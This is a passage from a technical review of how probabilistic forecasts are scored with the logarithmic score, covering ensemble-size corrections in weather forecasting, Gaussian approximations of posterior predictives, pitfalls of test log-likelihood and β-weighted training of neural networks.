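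A direct calculation can fail because the products become too small for a computer to store. If 1,000 components each have a density of 0.1, their product is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, far below the smallest positive number in standard double precision. The computer records zero and the score becomes infinite. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, use the usual remedy, the log-sum-exp function. If L_j is the log density under draw j and L is the largest of these, then

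mixture score = log M − L − log Σ_j exp(L_j − L).

At least one term in the sum is now exactly 1, so the sum can't be zero. Gal and Ghahramani report the quantity with the opposite sign, so higher is better in their paper. Their formula includes the constants for only one output. A model with D outputs needs D times the terms for log 2π and the noise variance.

Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to prefer the diagonal Gaussian for the logarithmic score, since the mixture also needs only about MD operations. The Gaussian saves more when a forecaster scores many outcomes against the same forecast, because its mean and variance need calculating only once. It also saves more for the CRPS. Krüger and colleagues report that the exact CRPS of a mixture takes up to the order of M² operations, while a Gaussian needs only a fixed number once its mean and variance are known.

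There are better reasons to use the Gaussian. It requires storing only D means and D variances per forecast, and it may be the only option when a forecaster publishes nothing else. It can also be safer when there are few draws, because the score of a joint mixture over many components may depend almost entirely on the one draw closest to the outcome.

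## Simulation studies of the Gaussian approximation

A simulation can directly measure how much a forecaster loses by replacing the true distribution with a Gaussian, but the size of the loss depends on the distribution the experimenter chose.

Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson used a Gaussian true distribution and varied the number of draws, so their loss comes entirely from having too few draws. Krüger and colleagues used a non-Gaussian distribution and increased the number of draws into the thousands. Both groups also tested their methods on real data.

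### Fitting a Gaussian to a small ensemble

Weather centres run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Each run, or member, gives one possible outcome, and the members together form an ensemble. Siegert and colleagues study a simple way to turn M members into a forecast density, which is to fit a Gaussian whose mean m is the members' average and whose variance s² is the sum of their squared deviations from m divided by M − 1. In the simulation, they drew the members and the outcome from the same standard Gaussian, with 100,000 repetitions for each ensemble size. The ensemble was therefore perfect, but the fitted Gaussian still scored worse on average than the standard Gaussian.

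The table gives this loss, calculated from their formula. The last column gives the standard deviation the members would need to get the best expected score, as a multiple of the true σ.

| Members | Loss (nats) | Best spread of the members |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.73σ |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.41σ |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.13σ |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.06σ |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1.02σ |

With five members, the true density at the outcome is, as a geometric average, e^0.56 ≈ 1.8 times the density of the fitted Gaussian there.

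The loss has two causes. First, the average of M members has a random error with variance σ²/M, which would add 1/(2M) to the expected score if the forecaster knew the true variance. Second, the estimated variance is unbiased but noisy, and the score penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. With five members, the noisy mean alone would add 0.10 nats and the noisy variance alone 0.36. Together they add 0.56, because an error in the mean adds more to the score when the estimated variance is small.

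For a given outcome y, the expected loss is

½[ψ((M−1)/2) − log((M−1)/2)] + z²/(M−3) + (M−1)/(2M(M−3)),

where z = (y − μ)/σ is the outcome's distance from the true mean in standard deviations. The digamma function ψ, which most statistical software provides, is slightly smaller than the logarithm. The first term is therefore negative: the average of log s² is below log σ², which makes the width term of the score look a little better. The other two terms come from the squared error divided by s², and they outweigh it. If the ensemble is perfect, z² averages 1. With five members, the three terms are then −0.14, 0.50 and 0.20. For large ensembles the total is close to 1/M, so doubling the number of members roughly halves the loss.

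### Why the formula needs four members

The formula divides by M − 3, and with three members or fewer the expected score is infinite. Three members can land very close together by chance. The probability that s² is less than a small fraction ε of σ² is about ε, and the error term is then more than 1/ε times its usual size. Variances ten times smaller occur a tenth as often but bring penalties ten times as large, so each further factor of ten adds the same amount to the expected score and the sum diverges. Any real test with three members would produce a finite average, but that average would not converge as more cases were added.

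With four or five ensemble members, the score has a finite expected value but not a finite variance, which requires at least six members. The standard error of an average score is therefore unreliable for such small ensembles, even with many test cases.

### The reward for exaggerating the spread

The last column of the table shows a side effect that matters when tuning a model. If the members are drawn from a Gaussian with the correct mean and an adjustable variance, the expected score is best when that variance is σ²(M−1)/(M−3), which is twice the true variance for five members. The extra spread protects against samples whose members happen to fall close together.

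The logarithmic score is still proper, because it evaluates the Gaussian that the forecaster issued, and a wider ensemble produces a better Gaussian on average. But the members of the wider ensemble vary more than the weather does, so a hydrologist who fed each one into a river model would see too many extreme floods and droughts. Siegert and colleagues point out that the CRPS, by contrast, rewards members with too little spread when it is calculated from a small ensemble without correction.

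A forecaster who wants both realistic members and a good score can keep the members unchanged and widen the Gaussian afterwards. With five perfect members, the best approach is to multiply s² by 2.4, which reduces the loss from 0.56 nats to 0.30. Doubling the variance of the members would reduce it only to 0.41.

### The corrected score

Siegert and colleagues derive a corrected score whose expected value is the same for every ensemble size from four upwards:

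corrected score = ½ log(2πs²) + [(M−3)/(M−1)] × (y−m)²/(2s²) − ½[ψ((M−1)/2) − log((M−1)/2) + 1/M].

The correction shrinks the error term and then adds or subtracts a small constant. Suppose five members forecast temperatures of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22°C, so that m = 20 and s² = 2.5. If the outcome is 23°C, the ordinary score is 3.18 and the corrected score is 2.31. If the outcome is 20°C, the ordinary score is 1.38 and the corrected score is 1.41. The correction thus makes the penalty much smaller when the forecast error is large and slightly larger when the error is small.

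On average, the corrected score equals the score of the Gaussian from which the members came, which is also the score an infinitely large ensemble would get. Meteorologists call such a score fair because an ensemble gets the best expected score when its members come from the same distribution as the outcome, so exaggerating the spread no longer improves the expected score.

The derivation assumes that the members are independent draws from a Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption was tested by simulating ensembles from distributions with heavy tails, skewness or two peaks, a million for each setting. The corrected score was always closer than the ordinary one to the score of the true distribution. The correction removed much of the loss from having few members, but not the loss from using the wrong shape, which would remain even with an infinite ensemble.

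### Thirty European summers

For a real example, Siegert and colleagues used System4, the seasonal forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). On 1 May of each year from 1981 to 2010, its 51 members forecast the average summer temperature over land in roughly the area of Europe. The forecasts were about 0.3°C too cold on average. With linear trends removed, the correlation between the ensemble mean and the observed temperature was 0.46, so the system had some skill.

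System4 was compared with climatology, an ensemble of observed summer temperatures from the other years. The climatological ensemble can have at most 29 members and contains no information specific to the year being forecast. Smaller ensembles were drawn at random from both sources, 1,000 times for each size, and the scores were averaged. Under the ordinary score, 29 members of climatology scored better than 10 members of System4. Under the corrected score, System4 scored better than climatology at every ensemble size.

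They also removed System4's average error, then added an artificial bias of about 0.15°C to a copy of the result. Under the ordinary score, the biased version with more than 20 members beat the unbiased version with fewer than 10. The corrected score again ranked the unbiased version higher regardless of ensemble size.

*The ensemble-adjusted Ignorance Score for forecasts issued as normal distributions* (Siegert, Ferro and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the study, generalises the correction to predict the score at any ensemble size, not only an infinite one. It splits the 51 members into groups of 10 and 41. The ordinary scores were 0.91 and 0.76, a difference of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.13. Adjusting the 10-member score to 41 members gave 0.74, close to the larger group's actual score of 0.76. A forecasting centre could test a new system on past years with 10 members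 and use this method to estimate how well the full ensemble will do.

The evidence that System4 beats climatology is weaker than the paper suggests. After correction for ensemble size, System4 scored 0.71 or 0.72, depending on the group, and climatology scored 0.83. The standard errors of these averages are between 0.10 and 0.17, and the paper gives no paired standard error for the difference. Climatology in this comparison included the summer being forecast, which gives it an unfair advantage, so its true score is probably somewhat worse. Thirty summers are enough to illustrate how ensemble size can reverse a ranking, but too few to establish which system is better.

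### When the correction is unwanted

Whether to correct the score depends on what the grader wants to judge. If a weather service always issues a Gaussian based on 10 members, its users receive that Gaussian, including the noise in its mean and variance. The ordinary score measures the quality of that forecast, and the 29-member climatology may have been the better forecast to use. Siegert and colleagues state that the correction would be wrong in this case.

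The corrected score isn't the logarithmic score of any forecast someone could issue. In the five-member example, treating it as one would imply a density that integrates to 1.37 instead of 1. Differences between the corrected scores of single forecasts therefore can't be interpreted as ratios of densities in the usual way.

The correction is useful to model developers, who often test with a small ensemble because each member takes computer time. They can also use it to separate improvements in a model's physics from the effect of running more members, and to tune parameters, since parameters chosen using the ordinary score would have to change whenever the ensemble size did.

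A grader who only needs to compare two systems could avoid the formula by drawing random subsets of the larger ensemble, each the size of the smaller one, and averaging their ordinary scores. This takes more computation, and it can't predict how a small ensemble would score if it had more members.

### A larger weather test

The 2019 paper also includes a test with far more data, from a 200-member ECMWF experiment in the summer of 2016. The test had about a million pairs of forecasts and outcomes for each variable and forecast period, although neighbouring locations are correlated, so these pairs carry less information than a million independent pairs would. Five days ahead, four-member ensembles scored worse than the full 200-member ensemble by 1.75 nats for temperature and 1.25 nats for wind. The correction reduced these differences to less than 0.1 nats.

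The correction narrowed the gap even though many ensembles were detectably non-Gaussian. A standard test rejected normality at the 5% level for 64% of the temperature ensembles and 38% of the wind ensembles. The remaining gap was close to zero for ensembles with little skewness or excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) and grew as either moved away from zero. Where the correction failed, it was too small, so the four-member ensembles still scored slightly worse than they should.

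### Forecasts with several components

*Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (Leutbecher and Baran, 2024) extends the correction to Gaussians with D components and a full covariance matrix. For a large, perfect ensemble, the loss from having only M members is about D(D+3)/(4M), so it grows roughly with the square of D. A diagonal Gaussian has no correlations to estimate, and its loss is D times the loss for one component, or about D/M.

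If the forecaster knows the true means and covariances, a Gaussian with the full covariance matrix never scores worse on average than a diagonal one. With 12 components and 16 members, however, noise in the full matrix worsens the expected score by 37.8 nats, compared with 0.9 nats for the diagonal version. The diagonal Gaussian therefore has the better expected score unless ignoring the correlations worsens it by more than about 37 nats.

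Ignoring the correlation of 0.9 between the two airports' temperatures causes a loss of 0.83 nats. The table gives the sum of this loss and the sampling loss.

| Members | Diagonal Gaussian: total loss | Full-covariance Gaussian: total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.96 | 3.34 |
| 6 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 7 | 1.37 | 1.00 |

The full matrix is worth estimating from seven members upwards. If the correlation were only 0.3, it would take 20 members.

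Leutbecher and Baran tested their correction on 91 ECMWF forecasts from autumn 2023, each with 100 members. For two-day forecasts of temperature at four points about 1,000 km apart, an 8-member ensemble scored 9.42 nats worse than the full 100, and the correction reduced this gap to 0.06. Without the correction, a 6-day forecast with 100 members scored better than a 2-day forecast with 12. For the 12 wind components at six heights, the correction reduced the gap between 16 and 100 members from 68.8 nats to 0.2. The correction was less accurate at longer range, where the ensembles were further from Gaussian, but even five days ahead it removed at least 88% of the gap in every case they report.

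The ordinary score can also favour the wrong correlation. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.9, ensembles of 6 and 12 members scored best when their members were less correlated than that. Under the corrected score, a 6-member ensemble scored best at 0.9.

### Members that depend on one another

Corrections for ensemble size are now common in weather forecasting, mostly for scores other than the logarithmic one. For example, *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) reports fair versions of the CRPS and the Brier score to allow comparison between ensembles of different sizes. These corrections assume that ensemble members are independent, which is not true for some newer methods.

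Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studies a neural network that corrects a weather model's forecasts. The network adjusts each ensemble member using all the others, which makes the members depend on one another. Roberts trained it on nine-member ensembles to minimise the fair CRPS, and it learned to make the spread about 20% larger than the forecast errors justified. Its nine-member forecasts of departures from the normal temperature for the time of year seemed better than the raw ones in weeks two to six. When Roberts applied the same network to 100 members, the results appeared worse than the raw forecasts.

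A second network that treated each member separately gave almost the same results with 9 members as with 100. Roberts's experiments concern the CRPS, but the correction to the logarithmic score relies on the same assumption. Siegert and colleagues had already warned that stretching or shifting members based on the ensemble mean could make them dependent on one another.

### From simulated outcomes to model draws

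The losses in these studies are much larger than those a Bayesian model with the same number of draws would usually have. Each member of a weather ensemble is a single simulated outcome, so the forecaster has to estimate the whole variance from the spread of the members. A draw from a fitted Bayesian model usually comes with its own noise variance, and the forecast variance can't fall below the average of these noise variances.

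Suppose every draw has the correct noise variance of 1, and the draws' means follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 0.1. A Gaussian built from the means and noise variances of five draws loses only about 0.01 nats on average. A Gaussian fitted to five simulated outcomes, one from each draw, would lose 0.56 nats. Applying the ensemble correction to five neural networks that each report a mean and a variance would therefore be a mistake.

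### What remains with unlimited draws

Krüger and colleagues used simulation to test whether the approximation is consistent. Under the logarithmic score, this means that the KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive to the approximation tends to zero as the number of draws grows. Consistency does not show that the posterior predictive is itself a good forecast, which depends on the model.

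Their simulation imitates Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a common way of sampling from a posterior in which each draw depends on the one before. Each draw gives a Gaussian forecast with mean zero and its own variance. The authors chose the distribution of these variances so that the average over infinitely many draws is exactly a Student t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and compared three ways of getting a density:

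- The mixture averages the Gaussian densities of the individual draws.
- The kernel density estimate simulates one outcome per draw, puts a narrow Gaussian bump on each and averages the bumps.
- The Gaussian approximation uses only the mean and variance of the simulated outcomes.

The mixture was by far the best. Under the logarithmic score, it needed only 50 draws to reach a lower median divergence than the kernel estimate with 20,000 draws. Under the CRPS, it needed 150. The mixture uses the exact density for each draw, while the other two methods simulate outcomes first, which adds noise.

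The kernel estimate does badly under the logarithmic score because its tails fall off too quickly. With 20,000 draws, the usual bandwidth rule gives each kernel a standard deviation about 15% of the forecast's. An outcome one forecast standard deviation beyond the most extreme draw is therefore nearly seven kernel standard deviations from that draw, and the estimated density is lower at the outcome than at the draw by a factor of about e^23. Such errors barely affect the CRPS.

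As the number of draws increased, the Gaussian's divergence stopped falling, as the theory predicts, but at a very low level. The KL divergence from this t distribution to the Gaussian with the same variance is only 0.004 nats, so the total expected loss over 100 forecasts is less than half a nat. With fewer than a few hundred independent simulated outcomes, noise in the estimated mean and variance would add more to the expected loss than the wrong shape does.

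The error is larger in the tails than on average. For an outcome five standard deviations from the mean, the t distribution's density is about 60 times the Gaussian's, a difference of 4.1 nats. Outcomes at least that extreme occur only about once in 10,000 cases, so they contribute little to the average, though they might still matter to an insurer.

All the draws in this simulation have the same mean, so the exact distribution is symmetric with a single peak, which favours the Gaussian approximation. The equal mixture with peaks at −3 and 3 had a loss of 0.46 nats, about a hundred times as large as in this simulation. The simulation shows that an inconsistent approximation can be almost harmless, but not how often real posterior predictives are this close to Gaussian.

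Krüger and colleagues also tested thinning, which means keeping only some of the draws, such as every tenth, to reduce the dependence between them. Keeping all 40,000 draws always worked better than keeping 4,000, though the difference was modest for the mixture. They recommend thinning only for the mixture, and only when storage or computing time requires a small sample.

### US economic growth

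In the real-data example, Krüger and colleagues forecast the growth of US gross domestic product one quarter ahead, for 74 quarters from spring 1996 to summer 2014. The model predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth and lets the noise switch between a calm and a volatile state. For each quarter, they used only data published by then. They ran 16 separate chains of 40,000 draws, which differed only in their random numbers.

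The exact posterior predictive is unknown here, so the comparison used the average score and its variation across chains instead of divergences. The mixture varied least at every sample size, under both the logarithmic score and the CRPS, and its scores tended to be the best. The kernel estimate varied a great deal when there were few draws. Agreement between chains shows that the computation is reliable, which matters because two researchers running the same model should get the same score. It does not measure the sampling error from having only 74 quarters, which all 16 chains share.

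According to the paper, there is little need for ensemble-size corrections in this setting. MCMC users have thousands of draws and can produce more with little computation. The corrections also assume independent draws, and MCMC draws are dependent.

The t simulation offers some support for their view that the Gaussian approximation's inconsistency may matter little for ranking models. A loss of 0.004 nats would rarely change the order of two models with similarly shaped forecasts unless their scores were almost tied. They also cite a 2016 study of economic models by Warne, Coenen and Christoffel as consistent with this view. A researcher who has the draws can check this by also computing the mixture score, and 50 draws may be enough if the forecasts are as simple as those in the simulation.

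## Experiments with Bayesian models and neural networks

Researchers often take a better logarithmic score as a sign that an algorithm has found a more accurate posterior. They also expect the model with the better score to make smaller errors and support better decisions. Most of the controlled experiments on these assumptions date from 2021 and 2022, and each assumption failed in at least some of them. Studies from 2025 and 2026 add results on Gaussian processes and regression ensembles.

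### A better score from a worse posterior

*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* describes an experiment with 100 simulated points in which y was x plus Gaussian noise. The noise variance rose with x, from 1.1 at x = −2 to 3.1 at x = 2. The Bayesian model fitted to these points could learn the slope and intercept of a straight line but assumed a noise variance of 1 everywhere.

This model has an exact Gaussian posterior, so the distance between it and any approximation can be measured. A very accurate approximation was scored on 10,000 new points, along with versions whose variances were multiplied by 5, 10, 15 and 30. Each increase in variance moved the approximation further from the exact posterior but improved the score.

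The exact 95% interval for the slope is [0.63, 1.07], which excludes zero, so an analyst would conclude that y depends on x. The best-scoring approximation gives [−0.29, 1.99], which includes zero, so an analyst using it could not draw that conclusion.

The law of total variance explains the improvement. If the slope and intercept each have variance u and are independent, the predictive variance at input x is

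1 + u + ux².

The intervals imply that u is about 0.01 for the accurate approximation and 0.34 for the widest one. Averaged over the inputs, the predictive variance is then 1.02 for the accurate approximation and 1.68 for the widest, while the average variance of the real noise is 1.81. The widest approximation's extra uncertainty about the line makes up for noise missing from the model, which improves the expected score by roughly 0.1 nats per forecast.

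The wide interval still misrepresents how precisely the data determine the slope. The slope estimate has a standard error of about 0.14 after allowing for the uneven noise. The exact posterior's standard deviation of 0.11 is slightly too small, while the best-scoring approximation's standard deviation of 0.58 is about four times too large. An analyst who saw the poor score would do better to estimate the noise variance as part of the model.

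The authors widened these posteriors deliberately, but their next experiment shows that ordinary tuning can also widen a posterior. They fitted a straight line to 500 points from a curve, again with a fixed noise variance. They approximated the posterior with SWAG, which keeps an optimiser moving around the best solution and fits a Gaussian to the parameter values it visits. A larger learning rate makes the optimiser take larger steps, which widens the Gaussian.

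Of the five learning rates from 0.001 to 10, the largest gave the best score but the worst approximation. With that rate, the interval for the slope was [−4.46, 0.74], while the exact interval was [−1.96, −1.79]. The average squared error around the best straight line is 2.5, five times the noise variance assumed in the model, so extra width from any source again improved the score.

When data are scarce, an approximation that is too wide can score better than the exact posterior even if the model is correct. With ten data points and the correct line and noise variance, approximations with four and five times the original variances scored better than the exact posterior, and the 95% intervals for their scores did not overlap with its interval. Even wider approximations eventually scored worse. The exact posterior predictive is the best forecast only on average over the possible true parameters,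 and for one set of true parameters and one small data set, the posterior can easily be off-centre. With a correct model, the advantage of a wider forecast should disappear as data accumulate and the posterior concentrates around the true parameters.

Checking an approximate posterior requires comparing it with the exact posterior, or with a long, reliable MCMC run where no exact answer exists. Another suggested check is simulation-based calibration, which tests an algorithm on data generated from known parameters. Margossian and colleagues later proved that a Gaussian with independent components must get some features of a correlated target wrong, which suggests deciding first which features of the posterior matter.

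### When the score and the squared error disagree

*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* also compares the logarithmic score with root mean squared error, which many papers report alongside it. In one experiment, the outcomes followed a sine wave with a noise variance of 0.1. A Gaussian process with a periodic structure recovered the wave well, with a root mean squared error of 0.355, but its noise variance was fixed at 1.6. A second Gaussian process, whose noise variance was estimated from the data, missed the wave and predicted values near zero. It had a better logarithmic score than the first, despite a higher root mean squared error of 0.737.

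The Gaussian formula gives rough estimates of the scores, where lower is better. With an error of 0.355 and a stated variance of at least 1.6, the first model can't score below about 1.19. The second would score 1.11 if its spread matched its errors. If the first model's spread had matched its errors, it would have scored 0.38, much better than the second.

Fixing the noise variance at sixteen times its true value is arguably unrealistic. In the paper's other example, the models instead fit all their adjustable parameters to 100,000 points. The outcomes follow a Laplace distribution around the line y = x, with a variance of 1. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. One model has the correct line but Gaussian noise, and the other has Laplace noise but a line whose intercept is fixed at 0.45.

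| Model | Logarithmic score | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Right line, Gaussian noise | 1.420 | 1.000 |
| Wrong intercept, Laplace noise | 1.389 | 1.025 |

The test set had 395,000 points, so chance can't explain either difference. The true distribution has an entropy of 1.347 nats, so the wrong shape worsens the first model's score by 0.07 nats and the wrong line worsens the second's by 0.04. The first model is the better choice for a user who needs only a point prediction, and the second is better for one who needs probabilities.

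This example also shows how a Gaussian approximation can change a ranking. If the grader replaces the second model's forecast with a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, the second model's score becomes about 1.44, and the first model now ranks first. The replacement removes the second model's better description of the noise but keeps its worse line.

### Why training on the score can fail

Many neural networks output both a mean and a variance, and researchers train them by minimising the same Gaussian score that they later use for testing. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found that this training can leave the mean badly fitted. ("Heteroscedastic" means that the noise varies with the input.)

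With v = s² for the predicted variance, the loss on one training point is

½ log v + (y − m)²/(2v),

apart from a constant. Training changes the network's weights in proportion to the derivatives of this loss. The first term doesn't contain m, so the derivative for the mean comes entirely from the second:

∂loss/∂m = (m − y)/v.

The gradient of half the squared error with respect to the predicted mean m is m − y, where y is the observed value. The Gaussian logarithmic score, used as a loss, divides this gradient by the predicted variance. This is sensible if the variance reflects real noise, because a noisy observation gives less information about the mean. But the network can't distinguish noise from its own failure to fit. Where its mean is still wrong, it learns a large variance to match the large errors, which shrinks the correction to the mean.

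Once the predicted variance equals the squared error, the correction has size 1/|y − m|. The better the network already fits a point, the more influence that point then has, which is the opposite of what happens with squared error.

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated the fault on an easy problem, fitting the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) with a noise standard deviation of only 0.01. The network first found roughly the best straight line and set its variance to match the errors. Errors above and below the line balanced, so training did little to bend the line. When one part of the curve began to fit, the variance there fell quickly and that part came to dominate the training.

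After 10 million updates, the network still hadn't fitted the whole curve, while a network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000. Dividing by the variance has the same effect on the mean as drawing training points less often where the variance is high. In the neglected region, the effective probability of drawing a given point fell from about one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

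### The β-weighted loss

The remedy from Seitzer and colleagues is to multiply each point's loss by v^β, where β is a number between 0 and 1:

β-weighted loss = [v^β] × {½ log v + (y − m)²/(2v)}.

The square brackets mean that the computer treats v^β as a constant when it differentiates. Without this step, the network could reduce the loss by changing the weight itself. The two derivatives become

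(m − y)/v^(1−β) for the mean, and

[v − (y − m)²]/(2v^(2−β)) for the variance.

Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary score. Setting β = 1 gives the mean the same correction as it would get under squared error, while the network still learns a variance. At β = 0.5, the correction to the mean is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation.

The next table shows the size of the correction for two points whose predicted variances equal their squared errors. An error of 0.01 is typical of noise around a well-fitted part of the sine curve, and an error of 0.28 is typical of a flat line drawn through the curve.

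| β | Correction when the error is 0.01 | Correction when the error is 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

A network flexible enough to fit every input has the same optimum for any β. The weight only multiplies the derivatives at each input by a positive number, so their averages are still zero at the true mean and variance. But a real network has limited capacity, and β affects where it uses that capacity.

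Seitzer and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a starting point. Their results generally support this, with more exceptions than the paper's summary suggests. The table compares 0.5 with ordinary training, and lower is better in every column.

| Task | Error, β = 0 | Error, β = 0.5 | Score, β = 0 | Score, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Energy" benchmark | 2.25 | 1.12 | 3.22 | 2.41 |
| "Naval" benchmark | 0.0021 | 0.0006 | −12.46 | −13.99 |
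| Motion of a sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | −7.97 | −9.28 |
| Robot arm moving an object | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | −18.72 | −24.68 |
| Images of clothing | 0.170 | 0.125 | −1940 | −1639 |
| Depth from photographs | 0.3854 | 0.3789 | 4.52 | 7.50 |

The error fell in all six tasks, but the score worsened in the last two. On "yacht", another benchmark, the error rose from 1.22 to 2.35. Ordinary training was also unreliable on the robot arm, where its scores had a standard deviation of 7.32 across five random starts, compared with 0.08 at β = 0.5.

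Changing the shape of the forecast distribution sometimes improved the score more than changing β. On the robot arm, a network that predicted a Student t distribution scored −30.44, much better than −24.68, but its error was larger, at 0.00117. Seitzer and colleagues suggest that these forecasts score better because they allow for uncertainty about the variance, which makes a wrong variance less harmful. Fitting the mean still competes for the network's capacity, so the better score again did not come with a smaller error.

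### A training fault, not a fault in the test

The score still works as a test despite the division by the variance, because a grader applies it to finished forecasts, where no gradient is involved. If a network predicts a flat line for the sine curve with the matching spread of 0.28, it scores 0.16. A perfect forecast scores −3.19, so the failure is easy to see.

The first four rows of the table show the same thing. The networks trained with β = 0.5 had better ordinary scores than the networks trained to minimise that score. The optimiser did not reach the minimum of the ordinary score, even though that minimum was in the right place.

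The β-weighted loss should not replace the ordinary score in testing, and Seitzer and colleagues advise against this use. Suppose the true distribution is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Setting β = 0.5 multiplies the full Gaussian score by the predicted standard deviation. The expected weighted score is then 1.42 for a forecast with the true standard deviation and 1.11 for a forecast with half of it. The overconfident forecast looks better because its weighted score is lower, although its ordinary score is 0.81 nats worse.

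An average test score can hide the cases that a network fits poorly. In the sliding-object task, a network trained on the ordinary logarithmic score predicted high uncertainty for a fraction of the data and fitted the rest very closely. The poorly fitted cases were the most important ones to model because they captured the physical interactions. Detecting this problem would require scoring those cases separately.

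### Predicting one label or ten

All the scores so far apply to one outcome at a time. In the Neural Testbed, Osband and colleagues also scored joint predictions of ten labels. Each simulated problem has two-dimensional inputs, two classes and known class probabilities.

For τ inputs, the KL loss is the average of

log [P(y₁, …, y_τ) / Q(y₁, …, y_τ)]

over problems, training sets, inputs and labels. The true probability P is the product of the τ true class probabilities. To get Q, the experimenters draw models from the forecaster's approximate posterior, multiply each model's τ probabilities together, and average the products. With τ = 1 this is a marginal prediction, and with τ = 10 it is a joint one. The average covers training sets of 1 to 1,000 points and three levels of noise.

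| Method | KL loss, one input | KL loss, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Dropout switches off random parts of a network to produce varied predictions. Langevin sampling adds noise to the training steps so that they sample the network's weights from the posterior. Prior functions are fixed random networks. Adding a different one to each member of an ensemble keeps the members' predictions different where there are few data.

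The plain ensemble and the ensemble with prior functions are almost tied when predicting the label of one input, but the ensemble with prior functions is better by 0.34 nats when predicting the labels of ten inputs jointly. A single network treats the labels as independent given the inputs, so its joint loss is about ten times its marginal loss. Langevin sampling has a joint loss less than eight times its marginal loss, so it benefits from representing the dependence between labels.

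The joint probability of ten labels is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A forecaster with several plausible models can gain by learning from each label, giving more weight to the models that predicted it well. Unlike a score on separate labels, a joint score therefore tests how well the forecaster's uncertainty would respond to new data.

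These are classification tasks, so they test the assumption of independence, not normality. A single probability completely describes the distribution of a two-class label, so an approximation has no tails or separate peaks to miss. The large gaps on ten inputs therefore do not measure how much a Gaussian approximation would lose by getting the shape of a distribution wrong.

### Two coins

Osband and colleagues explain the difference with two coins. One is fair. The other always lands the same way up, but the forecaster doesn't know which way and considers heads and tails equally likely. The right forecast for the next flip of either coin is 50% heads, so both forecasts score log 2 = 0.69 on any single flip.

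The right forecast for two flips of the fair coin assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of the four sequences. For the other coin, it assigns 0.5 to two heads, 0.5 to two tails and 0 to a mixture. Over ten flips of the second coin, a forecaster who treats the flips as independent scores 6.93, while one who uses the right joint forecast scores 0.69. Scoring each flip separately, with no update between flips, gives both forecasters the same total.

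The difference matters to someone who wants as many heads as possible. The best plan is to flip the second coin once, keep using it if it lands heads, and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. Over 100 flips, this gives about 75 heads on average, compared with 50 from the fair coin alone. The marginal forecasts are the same for both coins, so they give no reason to prefer this plan.

### The effect on decisions

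To test whether this matters for neural networks, Osband and colleagues used six of their methods to choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. At each step, the program drew one model from the method's approximate posterior and took the action that was best under that model, a strategy called Thompson sampling. They recorded regret over 50,000 steps, where regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action.

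Regret was highly correlated with the KL loss on ten inputs, but its correlation with the loss on one input was not significant. Six methods are a small sample. Thompson sampling also relies directly on differences between posterior draws, so it probably favours good joint predictions more than some other strategies would. The experiment left out Langevin sampling, the best method in the table, because it needed far too much computation.

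Methods that did well at joint prediction on ten inputs, or in the decision task, usually did well again when the experimenters changed the networks that generated the problems. But the rankings of methods on one input could reverse when the new problems were very different from the old ones.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves that a forecaster with a small marginal loss can still make decisions no better than random guesses, consistent with the coin example. It also proves that a forecaster with a small joint loss makes nearly optimal decisions in any problem whose rewards depend on the jointly predicted labels.

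The second result assumes bounded rewards, here between 0 and 1. If KL is the divergence from the exact posterior predictive to the forecast, a standard inequality limits the expected loss of reward to √(2 KL). A divergence of 0.005 nats therefore reduces the expected reward by at most 0.1. The Testbed's losses cannot be used as the KL in this formula, because they also include uncertainty that only more training data could remove.

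The same paper also makes the comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A small additional network, called an epinet, hardly changed an image classifier's accuracy or marginal score but greatly improved its joint score. It outperformed an ensemble of 100 classifiers while using fewer parameters than two of them. Randomly chosen photographs are usually unrelated, so the experiment needed a special method of sampling test inputs to reveal the differences. The size of the advantage depends partly on that method.

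### Gaussian processes and regression ensembles since 2025

*An accuracy-runtime trade-off comparison of scalable Gaussian process approximations for spatial data* (Rambelli and Sigrist, 2025) compares eight ways of making Gaussian processes fast enough for large spatial datasets. It uses the univariate score, which averages the Gaussian logarithmic score over separate locations, on simulated surfaces and on data such as house prices and satellite temperatures. In most settings, Vecchia approximations, which condition on a limited number of neighbours, gave the best accuracy for a given computing time.

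They scored predictions of the underlying surface on the simulated data and predictions of the noisy measurements on the real data. A good score on noisy measurements is weak evidence that the uncertainty about the surface is right, because noise can make errors in the variance hard to detect. Suppose the right variance for the surface at some location is 0.05 but an approximation gives 0.0125, which halves the standard deviation. The loss is 0.81 nats when scoring the surface itself. Scoring noisy measurements adds the noise variance to both variances, and if the noise variance is 0.5, the standard deviations differ by only 3.5% and the loss is 0.001 nats.

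*Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (2026) uses a joint score. One experiment simulated a two-dimensional vector field that follows a rotation rule, then trained a full Gaussian process and a much faster sparse one on 4,000 locations. The sparse model summarises the data through a small number of chosen points.

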